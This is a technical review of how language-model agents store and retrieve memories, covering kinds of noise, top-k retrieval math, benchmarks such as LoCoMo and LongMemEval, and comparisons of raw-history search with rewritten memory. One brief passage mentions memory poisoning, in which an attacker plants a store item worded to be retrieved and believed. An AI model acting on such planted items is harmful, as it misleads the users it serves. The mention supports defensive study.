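# Robustness of agent memory to redundant and irrelevant information

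## How an agent's memory works and what counts as noise in it

In this literature, an agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, giving it tools such as a browser or a booking system, until it finishes a task. The model keeps nothing between calls and works only from the text in its context window, the input it can read at once. An assistant that should know in November what a user told it in March therefore needs somewhere to keep that information. This is usually a memory store, a collection of text saved outside the model, which the agent can search.

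The alternative is to paste the entire history into every call. In 2023 the history rarely fit. Llama 2, a common open model at the time, could read at most 4,000 tokens (word pieces), which *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) estimates is about 60 chat messages. Some models now accept more than a million tokens, but anything beyond the limit still has to be dropped (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025, *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*). Long inputs also cost money on every call, and models read them less well. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that models of that year lost roughly 30 to 60 percent of their accuracy when they read a whole history of 115,000 tokens instead of only the relevant sessions.

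### Where the design came from

Fetching text for a model to read is older than agent memory. The technique, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, dates from 2020 and drew on fixed collections of documents. *Generative Agents* (2023) applied it to an agent's own past. The project put 25 simulated characters in a small town and logged everything each one observed in a "memory stream". Size was one reason to search the stream rather than read it all. The other was that the full stream "can distract the model", so the worry about noise is as old as the design. Each item received a score:

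score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Relevance is the item's similarity to the current situation, and importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when it saves the item. Recency shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the item was last retrieved, so it halves in a little under six game days. Retrieving an item resets its recency, so a useless item scores higher next time just because the agent retrieved it once. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), the released code sets all three weights to 1, and most retrieval-based memories still use the scheme.

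Later the same year, MemGPT borrowed from operating systems by treating the context window like a computer's working memory and the store like its disk. The model moves text between the two by calling functions. When the window is about 70 percent full, the program warns the model to save what matters. When it is full, the program evicts a batch of old messages, which stay searchable outside the window.

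### From a conversation to an answer

Suppose a user named Ruth plans her trips with an agent over some forty sessions. Part of its memory store looks like this:

| Saved | Memory item |
|---|---|
| 14 January | "I like a window seat." |
| 2 February | "Vegetarian meal on the plane, please." |
| 20 February | "Why does this spreadsheet formula return an error?" |
| 11 March | "I leave from Manchester, never Liverpool." |
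| 11 March | From a contact form she pasted in: "Home airport: Liverpool." |
| 9 April | "My sister's flight to Lisbon: she wants the front row." |
| 3 June | "My knee is bad since the operation. Put me on the aisle from now on." |
| 30 June | "No meat on the flight, as always." |
| 5 October | Agent's log: opened the airline's site, chose the fare, entered the saved card. |

In November she writes, "Book my usual kind of flight to Lisbon on the 12th." To answer correctly, the agent needs text from three stored items, the ones about Manchester, the vegetarian meal and the aisle seat. That text is called the evidence for the request.

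The first step in agent memory is saving information. Some systems save each turn of the conversation verbatim, while others save fixed-size chunks or whole sessions, and the size of these units affects what a later search can find. Other systems, such as the popular open-source framework Mem0, have a model rewrite the conversation as short facts. According to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), Mem0's model extracts facts from each session, compares each new fact with the five most similar ones in the store, and decides whether to add, update, delete or do nothing. Such a system could replace "window" with "aisle" after Ruth's message of 3 June, whereas a system that only appends would keep both.

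Indexing prepares the items for search. Wu and colleagues describe a store as a list of key-value pairs, where the search compares the query with the key and the model later reads the value. The key and value are often the same text, but they can differ. For example, the key for 3 June could be "Ruth: seat preference, aisle" and the value could be her full message, including the part about her knee.

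At query time the retriever ranks the items and returns the best few, using one of two main methods or both. Lexical retrieval ranks items by the words they share with the query, usually with a formula called BM25, which gives rare words more weight and corrects for item length. Dense retrieval turns the query and every item into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers (vectors) that represent the meaning of the text, and ranks items by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the query's. A lexical retriever would rank the item about Ruth's sister first because it shares "flight" and "Lisbon" with her request, while the item about her knee shares only "my", "on" and "the". A dense retriever has a better chance of connecting a "usual kind of flight" with a seat on the aisle, but it is worse at finding a booking reference or an error code, which has to match exactly. Many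 systems therefore run both and merge the scores.

The k highest-ranked items are called the top-k. Before selecting them, a system may use a reranker, a slower model that processes each candidate together with the query and scores it again. The reranker is too slow to run on the whole store, so the retriever first narrows the store to a pool. *Recall What Is Missing* (2026) describes this as a pool of P candidates from which the system selects at most K.

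The last step is reading. The program puts the selected items into the context window along with the request, and a language model, called the reader, uses them to produce the answer. The reader has no access to items the retriever didn't select.

### Measuring the search

The retriever might return five items for Ruth's request: the aisle seat, the vegetarian meal, the window seat, her sister's flight and "no meat on the flight".

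Recall@k is the share of the needed evidence that appears in the top k results. Here the top five contain two of the three needed pieces, with Manchester missing, so Recall@5 = 2/3, or about 0.67. Some papers use the same name for the share of queries whose evidence appears in the top k. If 15 of 20 test queries have their evidence in the top five, Recall@5 = 15/20 = 0.75. The two versions can differ widely on the same data when queries need several items, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

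Precision@k is the share of the top k retrieved items that are useful for the query. Here the aisle and the meal are useful, so Precision@5 = 2/5 = 0.4. A scorer who also accepts the second meal request, which is true and on topic, gets 3/5 = 0.6, although that request adds no new information. Precision is also limited by the number of useful items in the store. With only three, Precision@10 cannot exceed 0.3, however good the retriever is.

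Neither measure covers what the reader does next. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, a set of experiments on travel-planning cases, split the success rate into two factors:

Pr(correct answer) = Pr(evidence retrieved) × Pr(correct answer, given that the evidence was retrieved)

If the retriever finds the evidence for 80 of 100 queries and the reader answers 60 of those 80 correctly, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The equation assumes that every answer without the evidence is wrong, but a reader sometimes guesses right. For example, it could easily guess Manchester for a user who has flown from there all year. Measuring the two rates separately is still the quickest way to tell whether a poor memory needs a better retriever or a better reader.

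### Six kinds of noise

Whether a stored item is noise depends on the query. The spreadsheet question is a distractor when Ruth books a flight, but it is evidence when she returns to the spreadsheet. The categories below describe how stored items relate to one query, the request for Lisbon.

Some items, like that spreadsheet question, are unrelated to the request. A single one is harmless, but their number matters because each adds another chance that one of them will outscore the evidence.

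Irrelevant items on the same topic as the query are harder to keep out. The item about her sister's flight includes the right city and a seat preference, but the preference is her sister's. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking How to Remember*, describe a query containing the word "career" that retrieved a mass of sentences about jobs and careers. Relevant evidence can also look nothing like the query. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" and needs a crash log from two sessions ago rather than the sentence most like the question.

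Ruth has asked for a meatless meal twice, in different words. Repeated items like these are true and relevant, and are a problem only because they take up places in the top-k results. Agents also create them on their own. In *Memory in the Loop* (2026), agents saved the same constraint up to four times in different words, so a typical search returned eight items but only four distinct constraints.

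The window seat is a superseded item, true in January and replaced in June, but nothing in its wording shows that. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of a store that holds both "the service runs on port 8000" and, from after a migration, "the service runs on port 8080". A question about the port matches both equally well. *StaleBench* (2026) makes the general point that similarity search cannot distinguish the current version from the old one. An item can also go out of date without a newer version in the store. OpenAI gives the example of a note that a user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, which is wrong once that Saturday has passed.

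Contradictory items disagree without any sign of which one replaced the other. Manchester and Liverpool entered the store on the same day, so the dates do not help, and the agent has to weigh Ruth's own words against a form or ask her. Always trusting the newest item handles the June change of seat, but it fails if Ruth says in September, "Window this once, I want to photograph the Alps", because that request is an exception and the older preference still holds. Ding and colleagues therefore test whether an agent adopts a lasting change and whether it keeps an established preference when the newer item is only temporary.

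Agents that save what they did as well as what they heard produce records of failed attempts. The log of 5 October lists sensible steps towards a booking but omits that the airline refused the card. An agent that retrieves this log as a model to follow will enter the same card again. If the log included the refusal, it would be useful as a warning.

All six arise in ordinary use. Poisoning is a different problem, in which an attacker plants an item in the store, worded so that the retriever will pick it and the reader will treat it as true. Ding and colleagues run it as a separate condition, and defending against it depends largely on deciding who may write to the store and how far to trust them.

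### Memory in current products

Most agent memory systems in use now still resemble the 2023 design. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, splits its notes into small chunks, searches them by embeddings and BM25 in parallel, and merges the two rankings. Its *Memory search* documentation describes two optional settings for reducing noise. One halves a note's weight every 30 days, for users who find that stale information "keeps outranking recent context". The other makes the top results cover different topics when near-duplicates crowd them. OpenSearch, a search engine that developers build into their own software, has a similar combined search for agent memories, with adjustable weights for the two methods (*Hybrid Search Agentic Memory API*).

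Anthropic's Claude models can work without a ranked search. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model sees a list of memory files, chooses which to open, and edits or deletes them with commands. Because the model chooses files by name, clutter in the directory causes the same harm as distractors in a ranked search, and the documentation advises developers to delete files that have not been opened for a long time. ChatGPT relied on a list of saved memories in 2024 but has since moved towards rewriting them. OpenAI added a process it calls "dreaming", which synthesises information about the user into a summary, and rebuilt it in 2026. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* quotes the company on the need to offset "the staleness of saved memories".

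*Agent Memory* (2026), a study of how agent memory systems run, reports that maintenance is weak or absent in many of them, with items accumulating indefinitely and no policy for pruning them.

### The benchmarks that recur

The LoCoMo benchmark (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*) consists of long conversations between two invented people, written by language models and corrected by human annotators. The version in common use has only 10 conversations and 1,986 questions. Researchers usually leave out the adversarial questions and score the other 1,540, according to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026). About 150 scored questions therefore rely on each conversation's memory store, so one unusual conversation can change a score. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026), a company blog post, counts errors in the benchmark's answers to 99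 of those 1,540 questions, or 6.4 percent.

LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. Wu and colleagues place the sessions that contain the evidence for the answer among unrelated ones. Each history has about 115,000 tokens in LongMemEval-S, and 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens in LongMemEval-M. The researchers chose unrelated sessions that do not conflict with the evidence, so the benchmark mostly tests noise that does not contradict the answer, except in its questions on updated facts.

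MemoryAgentBench, by Hu and colleagues, feeds long texts to an agent chunk by chunk and tests four abilities: accurate retrieval, learning from examples, understanding a long text as a whole, and selective forgetting. To test selective forgetting, it includes FactConsolidation, in which later statements overwrite earlier facts and the agent is told to use the later ones.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is an older benchmark that uses Wikipedia articles rather than conversations. It has about 113,000 questions, most of which need facts from two articles. In its "distractor" setting, the model receives the two relevant paragraphs shuffled together with eight irrelevant ones, which a lexical search retrieved using the question. The noise is therefore on the same topic as the question, and every question comes with the same amount of it.

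## How irrelevant memories push the right one out of the search results

A top-k search returns the k highest-scoring items in the store, whether or not they help with the query. If a query needs one particular item, the search misses it exactly when at least k other items score higher. *AdaWidth* (Yang and Zhao, 2026) bases an analysis of embedding size on this condition. The age of the needed item and the size of the store affect whether the search finds it only by changing how many items score higher.

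### Counting the items above the evidence

Suppose the store holds N distractors, and each one outranks the evidence with probability p, independently of the others. The number ranked above the evidence, X, then follows a binomial distribution, and the evidence stays in the top-k if X is at most k − 1:

P(retrieved) = P(X ≤ k − 1) = Σ C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(N − i), summed over i = 0, …, k − 1

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. If p = 0.01 and k = 5, then with 100 distractors, one outranks the evidence on average, and the chance of retrieving the evidence is 0.997. With 400 distractors, four outrank it on average, and the chance falls to 0.63. With 1,000, ten outrank it on average, and the chance falls to 0.03. The retriever is equally good in all three cases, since it places the evidence above any given distractor 99 times out of 100.

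The chance of retrieving the evidence depends on how N × p, the average number of distractors ranked above it, compares with k. In this example, the chance is even at about 470 distractors. Cutting p to 0.001 raises that number to about 4,700. Raising k also helps, but with 1,000 distractors and p = 0.01, k has to reach 16 before the chance of retrieval passes 0.95, and the reader then gets 15 distractors along with the evidence.

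Better embeddings can offset the store's growth if p falls fast enough. Yang and Zhao assume that p shrinks exponentially with the number of embedding dimensions the search compares. Under that assumption, the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the store's size. Results on six retrieval tasks fit that relationship, though some queries needed far more dimensions than others.

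### Where the simple model fails

The value of p varies among real distractors. When Ruth books a flight, p is close to zero for a memory of a spreadsheet question and high for a memory of her sister's seat preference.

A store might hold 392 unrelated items that never outrank the evidence and eight items on its topic that each do so half the time. On average, four items then rank above the evidence, as with the 400 identical distractors, and the chance of retrieval is almost the same, 0.64. Adding another 400 unrelated items leaves the chance at 0.64, while adding eight more on the topic cuts it to 0.04. The simple model predicts 0.10 for any 400 additions, so it is wrong both times. The number of items that resemble the evidence is therefore a better guide than the total to whether a store is getting too full. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) expresses this geometrically, with the expected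 number of interfering items equal to the density of items around the query multiplied by the volume of the region in which an item would outrank the target.

Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) tested this competition in a simulation in *The Geometry of Forgetting*. They stored 1,000 facts over 30 simulated days, lowered each item's score as it aged, and queried everything on the last day. Without distractors, older facts were almost as easy to find as recent ones. With 10,000 distractors and the same age penalty, accuracy dropped steeply with age. When they used MiniLM, a small and widely used embedding model, retrieval collapsed completely with as few as 20 distractors per target from the same article. The simulation also corrupts the queries, so 20 is not a limit to design around.

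"Close to zero" is also optimistic for unrelated items. *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (2020) found that dense retrievers can rank strings of random letters above the right passage, and that this becomes more likely as the index grows. A retriever may therefore do well on a small test store but badly on a large one.

The assumption of independence fails too, because similar items get similar scores. If one question about spreadsheets outranks the evidence, others like it probably will as well. Suppose distractors come in groups of 20, where either the whole group outranks the evidence or none of it does, and the probability p that a given distractor outranks the evidence is still 0.01. Any one group can fill the top five, so the evidence stays there only if no group outranks it, which has probability 0.99^(N/20).

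| Distractors | Chance of retrieval at k = 5, independent | Chance at k = 5, in groups of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.95 |
| 400 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.61 |

Grouping makes retrieval worse in the small store and much better in the large one, because the failures are concentrated in a few queries. It also makes the usual remedy, raising k, less effective. Raising k from 5 to 20 would make retrieval almost certain with 400 independent distractors, but with groups the chance stays at 0.82 because one group still fills all 20 places. A memory system can therefore have a good average score and still fail nearly every time on one subject, quite possibly the one the user talks about most.

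*The Price of Meaning* (2026) argues that this kind of interference is inherent in retrieving memories by meaning. Its theorem covers memories that rank items by an inner product of vectors representing meaning, which includes dense retrieval. It assumes limits on how much information the vectors hold and how many directions meaning varies in. The theorem does not cover every possible memory, and it does not imply that a particular store will fail at a particular size.

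### Shared words and shared subjects

Lexical retrieval fails when a distractor contains the query's words and the evidence uses different ones. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of different wording using LIMIT, a dataset of short profiles of invented people and questions of the form "who likes X?". BM25 was nearly perfect on the original dataset. When they replaced the liked things in the profiles of a small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score dropped by more than 89 percent, compared with 38.9 percent for the Qwen3 embedding model.

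Dense retrieval copes better with synonyms, but it can lose the detail that separates two items on one subject. Barman and colleagues show this by testing embeddings on word lists from a classic psychology experiment. One list contains "bed", "rest", "awake" and "tired" but omits "sleep", and many people later remember having read "sleep". With a similarity threshold strict enough to reject every unrelated word, missing words like "sleep" still passed 58 percent of the time. The test gave single words to a model built for sentences, so the figure won't carry over to an agent's memory. But the cause is the same when a store holds ten remarks about plane seats and only one is Ruth's current preference.

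Unrelated items also affect the two methods differently. In the travel cases of Ding and colleagues, eight unrelated items did not hurt lexical retrieval, but they pushed the target out of dense retrieval's top three results in 18 percent of cases.

Sometimes the memory an agent needs shares neither words nor subject with the query. In *Keep It InMind* (2026), most memory systems recalled a stored fact almost perfectly when asked for it, even after 38 further sessions. But when a request depended on the fact without mentioning it, the fact reached the model's context in only 0.8 to 5.6 percent of runs with MiniLM embeddings and 2.4 to 12 percent with a larger embedding model. One system recalled a user's tree-nut allergy on demand and then recommended macarons, which are made with almonds. Asking an agent "what am I allergic to?" therefore reveals little about whether it will retrieve the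 allergy when a request depends on it.

### When every distractor shares the answer's words

Retrievers are hard to compare on ordinary benchmarks because the question often shares a name with the evidence and with none of the distractors, so BM25 finds the evidence by the name alone. *Entity-Collision* (Deng, 2026) removes that shortcut. For each of 32 invented entities, the protocol stores one correct item of the form "<entity> uses <answer> for <tag>" and K − 1 distractors that change only the answer. The question is "what does <entity> use for <tag>?". All K items match the question's words equally well, so BM25 ranks the correct item first only by chance, with probability 1/K. Any score above that comes from the embeddings, which Deng's system combines with BM25 in a weighted sum.

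Deng tested this on five kinds of answer (preferences, projects, technical facts, services and tools), with K up to 16. The table gives the share of queries for which the correct item ranked first, from the worst kind of answer to the best.

| Items per entity (K) | Random choice | With MiniLM | With BGE-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.31–0.43 | 0.32–0.45 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.16–0.32 | 0.18–0.31 |
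| 16 | 0.06 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.10–0.20 |

Deng stresses the gain over BM25, which is statistically clear for MiniLM on all five kinds of answer once K reaches 4. The absolute figures matter more to someone building a memory, because with 16 items about one entity, even the better result has a wrong item first four times out of five. BGE-large, which has more parameters and longer vectors than MiniLM, was 8 to 14 percentage points better on projects but 3 to 12 points worse on technical facts and tools in most comparisons. Deng also tried a method that counts three-letter sequences, which needs no model and much less computation. It helped only with services and tools, where the answers come from a short list of names such as "docker", and the gain on tools at K = 16 disappeared when the stored sentences varied in wording.

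As the design is described, the question fits all K items equally well, so nothing in it indicates which answer is correct, and no retriever should beat 1/K except by luck. The questions Deng used presumably contained another clue. Without knowing that clue, we can't easily tell which skill the scores measure, and the protocol is safer for comparing retrievers than for estimating how often a real memory fails.

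Results on real benchmarks are better. On the 500 LongMemEval questions, Deng's system put the right session first 81 percent of the time with the three-letter method, 86 percent with MiniLM and 87 percent with BGE-large. All three did worse on the 30 questions about preferences, at 37, 70 and 53 percent respectively. On LoCoMo, Deng calculated that choosing the best mix of BM25 and MiniLM for each question would put the evidence first 66 percent of the time, against 54 percent for the best fixed setting, which was BM25 alone. So the two methods fail on different questions, but neither the signals Deng tried nor a trained classifier could predict which one to trust.

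### What the limits of embeddings mean for a memory store

Weller and colleagues also proved that a vector of fixed length can't support every possible search result. Take n items, each stored as one vector with d numbers, and require that for every possible set of k items some query ranks exactly those k on top. The query must score each of them higher than every other item by at least 2γ, a safety margin. Then

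d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

In the proof, queries for two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit into d dimensions.

This result is only a mild constraint at the size of an agent's memory, although people often cite it as a reason to distrust embeddings. For 10,000 items, k = 10 and γ = 0.1, the bound is 33 dimensions, and MiniLM has 384. The constraint becomes serious for large result sets, since the bound rises to 1,354 dimensions at k = 1,000. These are lower bounds, and real needs are higher. When the researchers optimised the vectors directly for k = 2, without a language model, 100 items took more than 18 dimensions, while the formula requires 4. They still estimate, by extrapolating from these small experiments, that 1,024 dimensions are enough for every pair out of about four million items. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier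 for Retrieval Models?* (2026) likewise finds that the dimension needed grows only logarithmically with the amount of data, although its experiments also optimise free vectors rather than using real embedding models.

Real models do much worse than the geometry allows. On the full LIMIT dataset of 50,000 profiles, where each question has two correct profiles, embedding models' top 100 results contained less than 20 percent of the correct ones. Even when the search was limited to the 46 relevant profiles, the best model's top two contained less than 60 percent of the correct ones, though 12 dimensions are enough to solve that version perfectly. A shortage of dimensions therefore can't explain the failure. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) draws the same conclusion from later studies of LIMIT, and reports that dense retrievers also fall far short of what the geometry allows on realistic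 benchmarks. Its explanation is that the mapping from queries to vectors can be very hard to learn.

Part of the problem may be that embedding models barely use most of their dimensions. Barman and colleagues measured three models with 384 to 1,024 dimensions and found the variation concentrated in about 16. They attribute the interference they observed to this concentration, but it can't fully explain the interference, because BGE-large, one of the three models, showed almost none when they kept 256 or more of its dimensions.

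For a memory store, the theorem matters most when a request needs several items that have little in common, like Ruth's airport, meal and seat. One query vector has to lie close to all three and far from everything else. The model may be unable to produce such a vector, and adding dimensions may not help. Searching for each item separately avoids the problem. So does giving the candidates to a reader or reranker. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 LIMIT profiles at once, answered all 1,000 questions correctly. Another option is to store several vectors per item, which scored well above single vectors on LIMIT. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) analyses this approach. The theorem has no bearing on the simpler case of one needed item among many distractors.

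### Locating a failure

An agent can answer wrongly because the evidence never entered the store, because the search missed it, or because the reader had it and still made a mistake. It is rarely possible to tell which from the answer alone. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), a user had said that Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. Asked whether she would write one from a distant resort, the model replied "maybe". The search had returned two other memories about postcards, neither of which mentioned the hometown, though the reply by itself looks like weak reasoning.

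Adding storage to the two-factor formula from the first section gives

P(correct) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, given stored) × P(correct, given retrieved)

Suppose a test has 200 questions. The store contains the evidence for 180, the search finds it for 117 of those, and the reader answers 90 of the 117 correctly. Accuracy is 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.77 = 0.45. The system misses 20 questions at storage, 63 at retrieval and 27 at reading. If the reader did equally well on the newly found evidence, a perfect retriever would raise accuracy to about 0.69. A perfect reader would raise it only to 0.585.

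Like the two-factor version, this leaves out lucky guesses. With four-option multiple choice, guessing would add about 21 correct answers from the other 83 questions and lift the measured accuracy from 0.45 to about 0.55. Ding and colleagues avoid this by scoring every answer without the evidence as a failure. After they added eight conflicting memories, lexical retrieval scored 0.34 × 1.00 = 0.34 and dense retrieval scored 0.54 × 0.74 = 0.40. The totals are close, but the split shows that the lexical system needs only a better search, while the dense one also needs a better reader.

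Storage, search and the reader can each be tested separately. *MemAudit* (2026) tests storage by dumping the entire store and looking for the evidence there, then repeats the test through the system's normal search. It found that the evidence was often in the store but the search failed to find it. *MemTrace* (2026) tests the reader by giving it the correct evidence directly. Storage is worth checking first because, as *EdgeMem* (2026) points out, information lost when a memory is written is the only one of the three failures that later improvements can't undo.

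Studies differ on whether more errors occur because the search misses the right memory or after the search has found it. *MemCoRe* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined A-Mem, a system that saves conversations as linked notes, on LoCoMo. A-Mem had kept nearly all the information, but close to half of the evidence was missing from its top 20 results. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), where agents must fill in the details of a tool call from memory, missed retrieval was the most common type of error even for strong systems. By contrast, *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents give a user's memories too much weight, found that 61 to 62 percent of errors across three systems came after the search had returned the right memory. The difference was largest in MemTrace, where the search missed the evidence for 21 of 300 difficult questions and found it for 220 that the system still got wrong.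 The system solved the other 59.

Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks. When a question names its subject, the evidence is easy to find and the remaining errors come from the reader, but the evidence is hard to find when a tool call depends on an old preference that the request doesn't mention. Another part comes from how failures are counted. MemTrace checked whether a separate, simple retriever could reach the evidence, so the memory system's own search may have missed it in some of the paper's 220 cases. To find out which part of a memory system to repair, its builder has to log what that system's own search passed to the reader.

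## Deciding whether to store the raw history or a rewritten version

A memory store can hold either the original text of a history, cut into passages, or a model's rewrite of it as short facts, summaries or a graph of linked items. Rewriting should remove noise, such as small talk and Ruth's second request for a meatless meal. But the model has to select what to keep before anyone has asked a question. From Ruth's message about her bad knee, it might save only "Ruth prefers aisle seats". That is enough to book a flight, but it doesn't help when she asks which walking tour of Lisbon would suit her.

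Raw-history retrieval keeps the full history in the store and relies on the retriever and the reader model to pick out what is relevant. Three studies from October 2026 compared it with storing a rewritten version, and raw-history retrieval did better in most of the comparisons.

### Eleven memory systems against a plain search

*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian et al., 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons. It tests eleven memory systems with three language models: Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort. Some of the systems keep a flat list of facts or notes, some move items between short-term and long-term tiers, and some build graphs. Two use models trained by reinforcement learning to decide what to write.

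The questions came from LongMemEval-S and two benchmarks with more complex questions, PersonaMem-v2 and MINT-Eval. PersonaMem-v2 has multiple-choice questions about preferences that users implied but didn't state. MINT-Eval covers long streams of dialogue, code changes and Wikipedia edits in which many similar items interfere with each other. To save money, the researchers used a fifth of PersonaMem-v2 and a tenth of MINT-Eval. For Luna, they also used only 100 of the 500 LongMemEval-S questions.

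The raw-history baseline cuts the text into chunks of about 1,000 characters along turn boundaries. BM25 and dense retrieval each find candidate chunks, and a reranker selects the best ones. In a second version, the model checks whether those chunks are enough and searches once more if they aren't. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with Qwen3.6-27B and then with Luna.

| | LongMemEval-S | PersonaMem-v2 | MINT-Eval |
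|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history, one search | 77.6 / 82.0 | 46.8 / 45.1 | 28.6 / 29.9 |
| Raw history, up to two searches | 81.4 / 90.0 | 48.7 / 48.4 | 33.1 / 34.5 |
| A-Mem (linked notes) | 79.4 / 84.0 | 48.4 / 41.8 | 24.4 / 27.1 |
| MemOS (extracted memories) | 76.6 / 78.0 | 50.2 / 41.7 | 19.7 / 30.3 |
| PlugMem (graph) | 75.8 / 70.0 | 45.2 / 39.8 | 33.3 / 37.8 |
| Mem-T (trained) | 75.0 / 78.0 | 42.1 / 41.0 | 30.4 / 38.4 |
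| OpenViking (tiered files) | 58.8 / 63.0 | 38.7 / 38.2 | 18.6 / 24.2 |

Memory systems beat the two-search baseline in 9 of 99 comparisons across all systems, models and benchmarks, and in none on LongMemEval-S. The largest win was 3.9 points, by Mem-T with Luna on MINT-Eval. Wins on PersonaMem-v2 were smaller, such as 1.5 points for MemOS with Qwen3.6-27B and 2.0 points for the other trained system, Memory-R2, with the smallest model. Against the baseline that searches only once, memory systems won 22 comparisons and tied two. Much of the two-search baseline's lead therefore comes from letting the model search again, which a memory system could also do.

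The memory systems differ from the baseline much more in indexing time and token use than in accuracy. The baseline indexed the 100 histories for Luna in about seven minutes without calling a language model. The memory systems needed 12 to 127 hours, if they ran one request at a time, and 5 million to 232 million tokens.

The researchers matched the systems by retrieval scope, the share of a store's tokens that the model sees. They adjusted each system's top-k so that its share roughly matched or exceeded the baseline's. This is fairer than giving every system the same k, but it still favours large stores. LightMem, which extracts compact facts, reduced each LongMemEval-S history to about 9,700 tokens with Luna. The model saw 3.5 percent of those, or about 340 tokens per question. With the baseline's single search, it saw 1.9 percent of 122,500 tokens, or about 2,300. LightMem's lower score,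 77 against the baseline's 82, may therefore partly reflect the model seeing less text.

A comparison at equal length removes that doubt. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave six memory systems and raw-history retrieval the same token budgets, from 200 to 2,000, and tested each with eight retrievers. Raw history still scored higher overall. With 1,000 tokens on LongMemEval-S, the best raw version scored 73.2 percent and the best memory system 69.0 percent. The gap was widest on questions about facts that had changed (88.9 against 79.2 percent), even though replacing old facts is one of the main reasons to rewrite the history.

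### How rewriting loses evidence

An overall score hides how differently two memories can behave. He and colleagues therefore compared each system with the single raw search question by question. The memory benefit is the share of questions that only the memory system answers correctly, and the memory tax is the share that only the raw search answers correctly. It follows that

accuracy with memory − accuracy with raw history = benefit − tax

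SimpleMem, which stores short structured facts, scored 73.6 percent on LongMemEval-S with Qwen3.6-27B, 4.0 points below the raw search. Its tax was 12.0 percent, so its benefit must have been 8.0 percent. On PersonaMem-v2, the tiered system MemoryOS scored 1.4 points above the raw search, with a tax of 17.1 percent and a benefit of 18.5 percent. Some of that tax and benefit is due to chance, since each question has only four options, but MemoryOS and the raw search clearly succeed on different questions.

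To find out what lowers the memory systems' scores, the researchers gave the reader only the original turns that contained the evidence, then only the stored items made from those turns. Neither test involves a search, so a lower score on the second means that rewriting damaged the evidence. SimpleMem, OpenViking and Memory-R2 showed a clear drop on LongMemEval-S with the smallest model. LightMem and a graph system called MAGMA showed almost none, yet both did far worse in normal use because the search did not find the evidence in their stores.

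Annotators also checked how well the stores preserved a sample of 500 turns. Memory-R2 preserved 72.6 percent of them completely, PlugMem 79.6 percent and MemoryOS 98.4 percent. What a system discards depends on what its designers expected to matter. OpenViking had a stored item for 95.5 percent of the evidence turns on LongMemEval-S but for only 52.8 percent on PersonaMem-v2, where the evidence is often a passing remark.

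The details lost in rewriting are often small. One user mentioned that 500 points at a shop called FreshMart earn a $5 discount. Memory-R2 recorded that the user shops there more often because of the points offer, and the model later gave the discount as $1. Another user said that a backpack "arrived on 1/20", but SimpleMem recorded that the user started using it that day.

Evidence that survives can still become harder to find, and the study describes three ways this happens:

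- Fragmenting splits one turn into several items, and one that the answer needs ranks far below the others. LightMem spread each evidence turn on PersonaMem-v2 over almost six items on average.
- Diluting buries the evidence in a long profile or an elaborated note, so the item as a whole matches the question less well.
- Rephrasing replaces the user's words with others that are further from the question.

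Splitting a turn into fragments makes top-k retrieval more likely to miss needed information, as distractors do. If an answer needs three fragments of one turn, all three have to rank in the top k, whereas a single passage containing them would take only one slot.

### Adding rewrites to a plain search

Memory systems differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show which operation causes the harm. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a plain search and adds one operation at a time. The baseline, RAW-RAG, cuts the history into 256-token windows that overlap by 32 tokens. For each question, it retrieves the 128 windows whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and a reranker chooses 15 of them for the reader. On most benchmarks, the reader receives the complete turns those 15 windows came from.

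They first compared RAW-RAG with up to twelve memory systems per benchmark. One benchmark, MEME, consists of long histories in which facts change and stated rules make one change cause another.

| Benchmark and reader | RAW-RAG | Best memory system |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, GPT-4o-mini | 89.07 | 88.12 (MemMachine) |
| LoCoMo, GPT-4.1-mini | 93.70 | 93.05 (EverMemOS) |
| LongMemEval-S, GPT-4.1-mini | 87.53 | 87.40 (Memora) |
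| MEME, GPT-4o-mini | 39.30 | 37.06 (MemMachine) |
| MEME, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.19 | 44.71 (MemMachine) |
| MemoryAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini | 48.32 | 43.84 (Memora) |
| MemoryAgentBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53.41 | 47.88 (Memora) |

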